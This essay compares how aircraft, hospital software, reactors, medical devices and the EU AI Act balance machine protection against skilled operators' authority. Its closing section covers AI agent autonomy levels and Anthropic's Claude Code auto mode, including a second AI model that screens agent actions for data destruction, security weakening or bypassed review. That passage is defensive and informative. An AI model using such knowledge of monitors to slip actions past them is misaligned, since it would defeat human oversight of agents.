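MCAS overruled pilots because of a false sensor reading, but many airliners also have software designed to overrule pilots before they lose control. Engineers call this software flight envelope protection, because an aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds, angles and forces within which it can fly safely.

### Hard and soft limits in airliners

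Airbus uses hard limits. In normal operation, the pilot of an A330 cannot stall the wing, bank more than 67 degrees or, with the flaps retracted, pull more than 2.5 g (2.5 times the force of gravity). Boeing has traditionally used soft limits. On the 777, the control wheel pushes back when the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, but the pilot can bank further by continuing to turn it.

Hard limits let a pilot react fully without judging how much control input is safe. If a mountain appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back and get the steepest climb available without stalling or overstressing the aircraft. A pilot with soft limits has to find the safe limit by feel, when fear makes that difficult.

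The argument for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and that damaging an aircraft is better than crashing it. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew pulled about 5 g to recover, twice what Boeing had designed the aircraft to take. The aircraft landed with a damaged tail, and everyone survived. A hard limit of 2.5 g might have made that recovery impossible. But the dive began when the aircraft rolled past vertical while the crew were dealing with an engine problem, and a hard limit on bank angle might have prevented the dive.

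Hard limits have also saved an aircraft without effective help from the crew. UK Military AAIB's *Service Inquiry into the incident involving Voyager ZZ333 09 Feb 2014* (2015) describes a Royal Air Force version of the A330 whose captain moved his seat forward, trapping a camera against the control stick and pushing the stick forward. The aircraft dived at up to 15,800 feet per minute before its envelope protection recovered it. A soft limit would not have worked here because it depends on someone responding to the resistance.

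### Qantas flight 72

A hard limit is only as reliable as the data it uses. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth dived twice without any command from its pilots. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau explained the cause in its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

The aircraft had three units that supplied the angle of attack, and the flight computers normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed greatly from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead. This worked for a single false spike, but if the same unit produced another 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers could accept it as real.

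One unit began sending false spikes at 12:40 local time. The autopilot disconnected and the captain took manual control. His speed and altitude readings were fluctuating, so he flew by the standby instruments and the other pilot's display. Two minutes later, the computers accepted a false angle-of-attack reading and pushed the nose down as if the aircraft were about to stall.

The captain pulled back on his stick immediately, but the aircraft didn't respond for about two seconds and dropped 150 feet in that time. It lost 690 feet in all. Less than three minutes later it dived again, by 400 feet, and again didn't respond to his stick for at least two seconds. The first dive threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew landed at Learmonth, a remote airfield in Western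 Australia, 50 minutes after the first dive.

The captain had therefore stopped relying on the faulty readings before they did any harm. But he did not know that they could move the controls, because none of the messages on his displays indicated a problem with the flight control system. The computers on Air France 447 detected bad data and switched the protection off, whereas those on Qantas 72 treated bad data as valid and left the protection on.

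This was the only such dive in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340, and the ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused anything worse. Airbus then redesigned how the computers process these readings. The pilot behind Code7700 suspects that the investigators were too kind to Airbus. Even so, one accident without deaths in 28 million hours is not a strong argument against hard limits. It better supports giving crews a quick way to disconnect a sensor they no longer trust and telling them what else depends on it.

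### A block on prescribing

Hospital computers can also limit doctors to different degrees, but most ordering systems only warn a doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact badly. Clinicians ignore many of these warnings, especially those that seem unimportant, according to *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet.

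Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested something close to a hard limit on prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic strengthens its effect, which can cause dangerous bleeding. In a trial that ran from August 2006 to February 2007, the researchers randomly divided 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals into two groups. If a clinician in one group tried to prescribe the two drugs together, the computer blocked the order, and the clinician usually had to call the pharmacy to get past the block. The other group followed the usual procedure.

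According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for either drug, and 342 triggered an alert. The researchers counted a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened in 111 of the 194 cases with the block (57.2%) and 20 of the 148 without it (13.5%).

The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, but none were harmed.

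If the clinicians with the block had given up orders at the other group's rate, they would have given up about 26 instead of 111. The block therefore prevented about 85 risky orders and delayed four necessary treatments, or about 21 prevented orders for each delay. The trial didn't measure bleeding, so this ratio doesn't show whether the block did more good than harm. If a delay is as harmful as a serious bleed, at least 5% of the prevented orders would have had to lead to a serious bleed for the block to do more good than harm. The real share may well be smaller than that, because doctors can often use the two drugs together by testing the patient's blood and lowering the warfarin dose.

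Later research suggests that clinicians override most alerts and are usually right to do so. Felisberto and colleagues (2024) pooled studies of warnings about interacting drugs and estimated that clinicians overrode about 90% of them. In a 2018 study of intensive care in Boston, Wong and colleagues reviewed 2,448 overrides of various drug alerts and judged 82% of them appropriate. Blocking them all would have prevented more than four appropriate overrides for every inappropriate one. However, actual or potential drug injuries followed inappropriate overrides more often, at 16.5% compared with 2.7% for appropriate ones.

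Frequent false alarms also make correct warnings less useful, because a doctor who has dismissed nine pointless alerts is less likely to read the tenth. Removing weak alerts may therefore protect patients better than making every alert harder to dismiss.

### Guidance that hinders experts

Help can hinder experts even if it doesn't block their actions. Guidance that helps novices learn becomes useless or harmful as they gain knowledge, which educational psychologists call the expertise reversal effect.

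The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes a 2010 experiment by Oksa and colleagues. People read extracts from Shakespeare's plays, either with or without a modern English translation and explanations after each line. Novices understood more with the added text, while Shakespeare experts did better without it. The usual explanation is that the notes save novices the effort of working out what a line means, but experts already know, so they have to spend extra effort reading the notes and comparing them with their own interpretation.

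The effect is fairly large. Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod pooled 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, according to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*. Learners with little prior knowledge did about 0.5 standard deviations better with more assistance, while those with more knowledge did about 0.4 standard deviations better with less. The average beginner with plenty of help would outperform about 69% of beginners with little. In a class with equal numbers of both groups, giving everyone plenty of help would be only slightly better on average than giving everyone little, because the beginners' gains would be nearly canceled out by the other group's losses.

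These studies measured learning, and many of the "experts" were students who knew more about the topic than their classmates. The results do not show that a surgeon or pilot would perform 0.4 standard deviations worse with unwanted guidance. In the forwarder experiment, which is closer to real work, crane assistance did hinder experienced operators, but practice may remove that kind of interference, whereas it would not make a redundant explanation useful.

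### Acting after a good pilot would have acted

Experts also make mistakes that a machine could prevent. Even very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong AI suggestions. Some failures have little to do with skill. A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a tight turn, or dive while feeling level in cloud. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths happened when the pilot flew an undamaged aircraft into the ground.

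Lockheed, the US Air Force and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot.

Earlier safety systems relied too much on the pilot. Some gave warnings, which can be false and don't help an unconscious pilot. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) describes another system that recovers the aircraft when the pilot presses a button. This is adaptable automation, and its weakness is that a disoriented pilot often doesn't know anything is wrong.

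*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' three requirements in order of priority: the system must not harm the pilot or aircraft, must not interfere with the mission, and must prevent collisions. Because preventing collisions comes last, the system does nothing when acting might make matters worse. For example, it switches itself off if it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, according to the FAA VAIL Project. Such a rule might have led to a better outcome on Qantas Flight 72.

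To avoid interfering, the designers had to find out how late good pilots pull up. Test pilots flew towards the ground and recovered at the last moment they found comfortable, then rated their anxiety so that the team could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The "nuisance budget" is the gap between this moment and the last one at which a full-strength recovery would still clear the ground. Pilots do not regard the system as a nuisance if it acts within that gap. The trigger was about 1.5 seconds before the point of no return. The reasoning, Aviation Today (2018) reported, was that a pilot who was conscious and knew where the ground was would already have reacted.

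An invented example shows why a late trigger matters. Suppose that in a million low dives, ten pilots are unconscious or disoriented, and one alert pilot would pull up later than the trigger point. The system then makes ten rescues and one needless intervention. If the trigger came earlier, at a point that one alert pilot in 1,000 passes before pulling up, the system would make the same ten rescues but about 1,000 needless interventions, and pilots would probably turn it off.

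This design needs no estimate of the pilot's skill. It is based on the assumption that a capable pilot would have acted, so inaction is evidence that something is wrong, whether the pilot is an instructor or a student. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet. His instructor called "recover" over the radio, then saw the F-16 roll upright and climb.

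In tests that ended in 2010, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) made 1,670 recoveries without a failure. It entered service in 2014, and Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, perhaps because the page is older. The head of Lockheed's Israeli division repeated the higher figures in December 2026 and called them a minimum, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is about to install the system on its F-16s. The US Navy will also begin installing it on two types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

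It is not always clear what counts as a save. By 2022 the Air Force also credited the system with saving three F-22s, but Lockheed was sure of only one. In one of the other two cases, the pilot pulled up after hearing a warning, before the system took control. But when a pilot is unconscious and diving at the ground, there is little doubt that the plane would otherwise have crashed. The evidence for this system is stronger than for most of the systems that adjust to an operator's skill.

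Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms was the biggest reason they trusted the system. Two arrows on the display move towards each other as the system gets closer to acting, so that it does not surprise the pilot. But the researchers worried that pilots might use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than before, or count on the system to save them.

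Airliners are a harder case because they are not designed to pull 5 g. Their recovery has to be gentler and so begin earlier, when an alert crew might still be about to act. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes Bateman, an engineer who worked on ground-proximity warnings, proposing an automatic pull-up that would wait at least six to nine seconds after the "pull up" alarm. In 2018, Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today that they had no plans for such a system.

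### Ways past the machine

A machine that can overrule an expert will sometimes be wrong, so designers usually let the operator override it. They can allow the override immediately, or first ask for a reason, require a second person's agreement or impose a delay.

An immediate override is the only one of these options that suits an emergency lasting seconds, but it also lets through mistakes made in panic. The team that tested an early version of Auto GCAS at first let pilots override it at any time. *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems*, from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, reports that the testers changed their minds because even a slight push on the stick in the wrong direction could send the aircraft below its minimum safe height. A disturbance of 0.3 seconds could make it lose hundreds of feet.

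The system in service has a pilot override, and *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats letting the pilot intervene as part of doing no harm. A sensible compromise is to require a deliberate action, such as pressing a separate button, so that a startled pilot does not cancel a rescue by moving the stick. Pilots can also turn the system off beforehand. Bateman thought an airliner system would need an off switch too, at least until it matured, although pilots would not fully trust a system that needed one.

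Asking for a reason takes longer but can work well. Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested it in a randomised trial on antibiotics for colds and similar infections, which antibiotics do not cure. Some doctors who ordered one were asked to type a justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. They could still prescribe if they left it blank, but the record stated that they had given no justification. Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in these doctors' practices and from 24.1% to 13.1% in practices without any of the trial's measures. A specialist with a good reason can type it in seconds, while someone acting out of habit has to stop and think. If the prompt appears too often, people will probably type anything to dismiss it.

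A second person can notice what the first has missed, as the off-duty pilot did on the Lion Air flight that landed safely. That pilot was already in the cockpit, but the Philadelphia doctors had to reach a pharmacist by telephone. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies of two nurses checking a drug before giving it and found too little good evidence that this prevents errors. The second person may trust the first, particularly if the first is senior.

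A delay gives the operator time to reconsider without involving anyone else, but it slows an expert who is right as much as a beginner who is wrong. It suits actions that can wait, such as changing an alarm limit at a chemical plant during a quiet shift. In medicine, an hour's delay may be harmless for one patient and dangerous for another on the same drug.

The choice depends on how well each obstacle separates good overrides from bad ones. Let s be the share of attempted overrides that are right, H the harm from letting a wrong one through and D the harm from stopping a right one. If an obstacle stops a share u of the wrong overrides and a share v of the right ones, then

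net benefit per attempt = u(1 − s)H − vsD.

A complete block stops every override, right or wrong, so u and v are both 1. Suppose that asking for a reason stops half of the wrong overrides and 5% of the right ones, and that 80% of overrides are right. With H = 2 and D = 1, asking for a reason has a net benefit of 0.16, while the block does more harm than good (−0.4). With H = 20, the block has the larger net benefit, 3.2 compared with 1.96. The two options have equal net benefit when a wrong override does 7.6 times as much harm as stopping a right one. The harm of flying into a mountain is far above that threshold, while the harm of wrongly overriding most drug alerts is probably below it.

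## Do regulators ask for a skilled operator or a machine that needs less skill?

In July 2025 the FAA published rules for a kind of light aircraft that must stay under control in likely circumstances, whatever its pilot does. The rules are part of *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2025), usually called MOSAIC. Most of MOSAIC concerns light-sport aircraft, which need no FAA approval of their design, and sport pilots, who train for fewer hours than private pilots and may carry only one passenger.

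### Aircraft with simplified flight controls

CustomsMobile's *Special requirements for light-sport category aircraft with simplified flight controls* reproduces the regulation, which sets three conditions. Automation must control the flight path and power, so that the pilot can intervene but has no primary flight controls. The design must prevent loss of control in likely circumstances, regardless of what the pilot does. The pilot must have a quick and safe way to stop or change the flight that is protected against accidental use. In practice, the pilot asks for a climb or a turn, and software works out how to move the control surfaces.

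These requirements go further than Airbus's hard limits because an aircraft with simplified controls has no ordinary controls to fall back on. On Air France 447, control passed to the pilots when the computers lost their speed data. Designers of a simplified aircraft need some other safe outcome when a sensor fails. The difficulty will depend on which failures count as "likely circumstances".

According to the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet*, pilots at every level of licence, including airline captains, must have training and an instructor's endorsement for each model of aircraft with simplified controls that they fly. The FAA sets no minimum hours for this training and leaves the instructor to judge when the pilot is proficient. A sport pilot can qualify to fly helicopters with 30 hours of flying, compared with 40 for a private helicopter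 licence, but may fly only helicopters with simplified controls.

A licence earned in such an aircraft is valid only for that model. The pilot needs more training and another endorsement to fly another simplified model in the same class, and must pass a further practical test to fly with conventional controls. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Operations for Sport Pilots*, guidance drafted in 2025, explains that these aircraft depend on automation instead of hand-flying skill. Hours in command of a simplified helicopter therefore don't count towards the 35 required for a commercial helicopter licence.

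Angle of Attack's *Inapplicability of Simplified Flight Controls Aircraft Experience Credit* lists similar exclusions for aeroplanes and airline licences. As an exception, people who take their private pilot test in a simplified aircraft can count their solo hours in it, although their licence is still restricted to one model.

The FAA's caution fits the experience of the Swedish forestry students, who found it harder to give up boom-tip control than to start using it. But the caution also gives anyone who hopes to fly for a living a good reason to avoid the easier aircraft, since they would have to repeat many of their flight hours.

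### Permission without aircraft

As of October 2026, no aircraft seem to have the new designation. According to the FAA's *MOSAIC Rule Frequently Asked Questions*, the manufacturer of a light-sport aircraft signs a statement that each aircraft meets standards the FAA has accepted, and the FAA may audit the first aircraft of a new model if it has the resources. A manufacturer can't sign that statement until the FAA has accepted a standard.

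The certification rules took effect on 24 July 2026. Eight days earlier, according to AVweb's *FAA Accepts New MOSAIC Light-Sport Standards*, the FAA accepted standards for aeroplanes, gliders, gyroplanes and powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and cruise on wings. Manufacturers cannot use any of these standards to claim the simplified-controls designation. The FAA has accepted a standard for "indirect" flight controls, but meeting it doesn't earn the designation either.

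The FAA's *Light-Sport Category Aircraft*, updated on 6 October, lists no helicopter standard. ASTM (2026), the organisation that writes these standards, began one in February and lists it as out for a vote. Sport pilots are therefore allowed to fly a kind of helicopter that nobody can yet sell them. The delay extends beyond aircraft with simplified controls. *MOSAIC Snag Prompts Powered Parachute Petition* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a maker of powered parachutes has asked for a temporary exemption because its aircraft have no accepted standard either.

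A more basic dispute concerns the control stick. Companies developing simplified controls have mostly chosen something that looks like an ordinary stick, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. But in explaining the rule, the FAA classed joysticks, yokes and control sticks as primary flight controls, which these aircraft are not allowed to have. If the agency keeps that interpretation, companies may have to replace the stick with buttons or a screen, even though the software would do the same work. As of its 2026 briefing for pilots, *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)*, the FAA had still not determined what simplified controls would look like.

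### When the pilot cannot fly

Garmin's Autoland replaces a pilot's skill for the rest of a flight. It picks an airport, flies there, announces itself by radio, lands and shuts down the engines. The Air Current traces Autoland to the crash of a Learjet whose pilots had not answered controllers for nearly four hours after the cabin lost pressure.

A passenger who has never flown an aeroplane can start Emergency Autoland by pressing a button, and the system can also start by itself. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, it checks whether the pilot responds after erratic flying or an automatic emergency descent, and takes over if the pilot does not. More than 2,000 aeroplanes had the system by June 2026, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026).

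Garmin's Emergency Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when both pilots were conscious. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a twin-engine aeroplane with no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet from Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, Autoland engaged, and the aircraft landed itself at an airport near Denver.

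The operator said the pilots chose to leave the system on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. It also blamed the system's "binary (all-or-nothing)" design. The pilots watched the system and were ready to take over.

Meanwhile, the aircraft's automatic voice kept announcing "pilot incapacitation", and a controller described the aeroplane as having no radio. A check for responses detects only whether the pilot acts, so it can't distinguish an unconscious pilot from one who has decided to leave the controls alone. The false message did no harm in this case, but controllers would have learned more if the system had let a conscious crew hand over the flying and keep the radio.

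The pilot can also switch Autoland off at any time, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, which protects a competent crew from a faulty system. But a pilot short of oxygen can be awake and able to press a button while confused, so responding is weak evidence of being fit to fly. Autoland doesn't reduce the training its pilot needs. The FAA accepts it as a backup for a qualified pilot, whereas simplified controls are a reason to ask for different qualifications.

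### Licensed reactor operators and Part 53

Nuclear regulators have long demanded a lot from both operator and machine. Automatic systems shut a reactor down when measurements pass set limits, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still requires anyone working the controls of an ordinary power reactor to be an operator it has licensed or a trainee with a licensed operator beside them. Candidates for a license take a written examination and an operating test, part of which is on a simulator.

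The licence covers a particular plant and lasts six years. To keep it active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls behind must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision before working alone again. Operators also take an operating test every year. These requirements are a much closer check on current skill than the three take-offs and landings that let an American pilot carry passengers.

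The operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania were licensed, but that did not prevent the accident there in 1979. A stuck valve was letting cooling water escape, and the emergency pumps started automatically. The operators misread their instruments, thought the system was too full and cut back the flow. Part of the core melted. The presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been fairly minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It also criticised their training and the confusing control room, so operator error only partly explains the accident.

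Part 53, the NRC's new rules for advanced reactors, relies more on a plant's design than on operator skill when the plant can do without quick human action. The NRC proposed the rules in October 2024 and made them final in 2026. The proposal separated plants that need operators to limit an accident from "self-reliant" ones, which had to meet two requirements that Three Mile Island would have failed. A self-reliant plant had to stay within its safety limits without anyone acting, and plausible operator mistakes could not be able to defeat its protection.

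Operators at a self-reliant plant can work under a general licence. The plant's owner trains and tests them under an NRC-approved programme, and the NRC does not examine them individually. Someone must still be responsible for the reactor at all times and able to shut it down.

A test in April 1986 gave evidence that a reactor can protect itself in this way. Engineers at Experimental Breeder Reactor II in Idaho cut the power to its main coolant pumps while it was running at full power, with the automatic shutdown disabled. As the reactor heated up, its materials expanded and the nuclear reaction died down without damage. But this was a planned test of one small reactor. For a new design, the case for a lighter licence rests largely on analysis, and the 737 MAX shows how much can depend on an assumption in such an analysis. A wrong assumption about a reactor would affect both the plant and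 the preparation of the people who have to deal with the failure.

### Software for doctors and for patients

The FDA treats some medical software differently depending on whether its intended user is a professional. Under a law that Congress passed in 2016, decision software is not a medical device, and so needs no FDA review, if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
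- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

The same program offered to patients doesn't qualify for this exemption, because patients are not health professionals. It may need review as a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for many low-risk apps. The FDA previously expected exempt software for professionals to offer several options. Under its current guidance, from January 2026, it does not intend to object to a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold.

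The law distinguishes users by professional qualification. It treats a newly qualified doctor and a specialist with thirty years' experience as equally able to check a program's reasoning, although the mammography experiment found that inexperienced radiologists were far more easily misled. The exemption doesn't cover programs that read mammograms, because they analyse images. But beginners could have similar trouble with a program that suggests a drug from a patient's notes, and the law makes no allowance for this.

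When the FDA reviews a device for people without specialist skill, it can ask whether they can use it. In 2004 it allowed a home defibrillator to be sold without a prescription. In 2018 it authorised a program, then called IDx-DR, that detects diabetic eye disease without an eye specialist's interpretation. The staff who took the photographs in its main trial had no previous experience and received four hours of training. In both cases, the manufacturer had to show that the machine and an ordinary user worked well together, which tests the match between them more directly than a licence does.

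### Competent overseers in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires both a controllable machine and a competent person. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI for choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop the system. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

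Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Act requires no examination or minimum experience. A bank therefore decides for itself whether its overseers are competent, much as a warehouse does with its forklift drivers, though a regulator can ask the bank to justify its choice.

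The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from a face or another physical feature. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Under amendments that the EU institutions agreed in May 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cars and aircraft stay mostly under their own safety laws, so articles 14 and 26 do not directly govern an autopilot or a driver-assistance system.

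Nobody knows yet how well article 14 will work. It is easy to check that a system has a stop button, but harder to show that a tired employee with two hundred cases to review will notice the one the system got wrong. Most of the evidence on automation bias suggests that telling people about it won't be enough.

### How the regimes compare

| Regime | What is certified | Who checks skill | Do privileges transfer? | Who may override |
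|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft with simplified controls | Each aircraft, based on the manufacturer's statement | An instructor, plus an examiner for a new class of aircraft | No, each model needs an endorsement | The pilot can change or stop the flight but should not be able to cause loss of control |
| Garmin Autoland | The system in each type of aircraft | Nobody checks a passenger; pilots need their usual licence | Passengers need none | The pilot can switch it off |
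| Ordinary US reactors | The plant and each operator | The NRC | No, the licence names the plant | Automatic systems can shut the reactor down, and so can operators |
| Self-reliant reactors under Part 53 | The plant and its training programme | The plant's owner | No, permission belongs to the job at that plant | Operators can shut the reactor down, but safety should not depend on it |
| FDA, exempt software for professionals | Nothing | Professional licensing bodies | Yes, to any exempt program | The professional |
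| FDA, devices for patients | The device, where the FDA requires review | Nobody, though tests may include ordinary users | Patients need none | Usually the patient, by ignoring the advice |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system, often by its developer's own assessment | The deployer | No general rule | The overseer |

The aviation and nuclear rules that depend least on the operator's skill also restrict which machines the operator may move to next. This makes sense because a pilot whose aircraft prevents every stall has given little evidence of being able to handle one that doesn't. Medical licences, by contrast, let doctors move freely between software programs, although a doctor who knows one program's weaknesses may know nothing about another's.

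### Could a machine judge its operator?

None of these regimes has a procedure for a machine that raises or lowers its operator's authority according to a live estimate of the operator's skill. Autoland comes closest, but it checks only whether the pilot responds. Driver monitoring systems check attention. In every regime that requires skill, a person or an organisation judges that skill beforehand.

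The rules don't clearly forbid such a machine either, but it would be hard to reconcile with some of them. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that an overseer be able to disregard a high-risk system's output. A system that removed this power from overseers it rated as weak might well break that rule. MOSAIC's endorsements for each model are also based on the assumption that the model behaves the same way for everyone who flies it.

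Medical devices offer a possible starting point. Since 2022 American law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a device along with the device itself. The manufacturer describes the changes, how it will test them and what could go wrong. The AI Act has a similar provision for changes that a developer sets out in advance. A surgical robot with four levels of help would probably not need such a plan just to switch between them, because the FDA could review all four and the switching rule together. It might need one if the program that estimates a surgeon's skill kept learning from new surgeons.

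The manufacturer would then have to show how rarely the machine trusts the wrong person. Let f be the share of operators who are unskilled, e the share of those whom the machine wrongly trusts, and r the rate of serious accidents when an unskilled operator has full authority. Then

accident rate from misplaced trust = f × e × r.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of operators are unskilled and that an unskilled operator with full authority has a serious accident every 10,000 hours. If the regulator accepts one such accident in 10 million hours, the machine may give full authority to at most 2% of unskilled operators. To show this with 95% confidence, the manufacturer would have to test the machine on 149 unskilled people without it rating any of them as skilled. In the Milan experiment, 12 new novices were rated as skilled in 2 of 24 cases.

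Better protection elsewhere in the machine makes its estimate of operator skill easier to certify. If hard limits or an automatic recovery made accidents by wrongly trusted operators ten times rarer, the machine could be allowed to wrongly trust up to 20% of unskilled operators, and a test with 14 people and no errors would be enough. For many manufacturers, adding this protection may be cheaper than measuring skill precisely enough to do without it.

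A cautious regulator might at first let the estimate only reduce an operator's authority below what their licence allows, so that a beginner never gets more control than under the existing rules. But taking control from a competent person can also cause an accident, as it did on Qantas Flight 72, where passengers were injured. The manufacturer would therefore have to test skilled operators too, including some with unusual styles, and show that losing authority during a difficult manoeuvre would not leave them worse off.

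## Should AI agents give experienced users more freedom?

Few of these rules cover how much an ordinary AI agent may do for a beginner or a specialist, so the companies that make and use agents mostly decide for themselves. Skilled operators in surgery usually get a machine that does less, but giving experienced users of agents more freedom usually means letting the agent do more without asking. The theory is that these users will notice when it goes wrong.

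*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no agreed definition of an agent. A workable definition, from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic is an American AI company whose agent, Claude Code, writes and runs software for its users.

The traditional safeguard is a permission prompt. Before the agent runs a command or changes a file, it shows the user the action and waits for approval, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale. Full auto-approval moves the agent to about level 7, though users can still interrupt it. Many developers use full auto-approval, according to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from the software security group OWASP, and the agent then has all of the developer's permissions.

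### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy by the role it leaves for the user. From least to most autonomous, the roles are:

- **Operator.** The user plans and leads the work, and the agent helps on request. (This is a narrower meaning of "operator" than anyone who directs a machine.)
- **Collaborator.** User and agent plan together and divide the tasks, and the user can take over any of them.
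- **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's advice and preferences. The user can request changes but may not be able to take control.
- **Approver.** The agent involves the user only when it gets stuck, needs something like a password or reaches a consequential action.
- **Observer.** The user can read a log of what the agent does and press an emergency off switch.

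A developer can choose among these roles regardless of how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every step, and a weak one can work alone on a simple task.

Feng and colleagues don't assign roles by skill, but some roles clearly depend on it, such as the consultant, who needs relevant expertise. They recommend the operator role, in which the agent has the least autonomy, for high-stakes work that requires a lot of expertise and for people who are learning. A specialist may therefore want an agent that does less, for much the same reason as a surgeon.

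Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates". An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may work, given its tools and surroundings. The certificate would describe only the agent, so it could not show whether a user acting as approver was able to judge what they were approving. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and agree to everything.

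### What experienced users do

Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users let the agent run with full auto-approval more often than newer users, but also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

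Anthropic thinks people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Beginners check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. The best evidence for this view is that experienced users interrupt more often, since people who had stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less.

However, not every interruption catches a mistake. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of who is supervising.

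Habit and convenience could explain part of the rise in auto-approval. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may have turned on auto-approval only once they found the setting or got tired of clicking.

Selection may also explain the figures. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day or more. People who use a coding agent that heavily may well have been professional programmers from the start, and more willing than most to let it act on its own. Comparing the same people's early and late sessions would distinguish a change in behaviour from a difference between light and heavy users.

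All three explanations are probably partly right. The study is decent evidence that experienced users still supervise, but not that they supervise well, because it didn't measure whether their interruptions prevented harm. Interrupting also works only if the user can undo what the agent has already done, so it is a reasonable way to supervise changes to a draft but comes too late for a message already sent to a customer.

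### One automated check for everyone

In August 2026 Anthropic decided to replace most permission prompts with an automated check in new Claude Code sessions for most individual and team subscribers, almost regardless of their experience (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October the company said it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. Users can still choose another mode, and administrators can set one for their whole organisation.

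According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check automatically allows the agent to read and search files. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later. A second AI model examines most other actions for anything that could destroy data, weaken security, send information outside or bypass a review. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to a bad decision.

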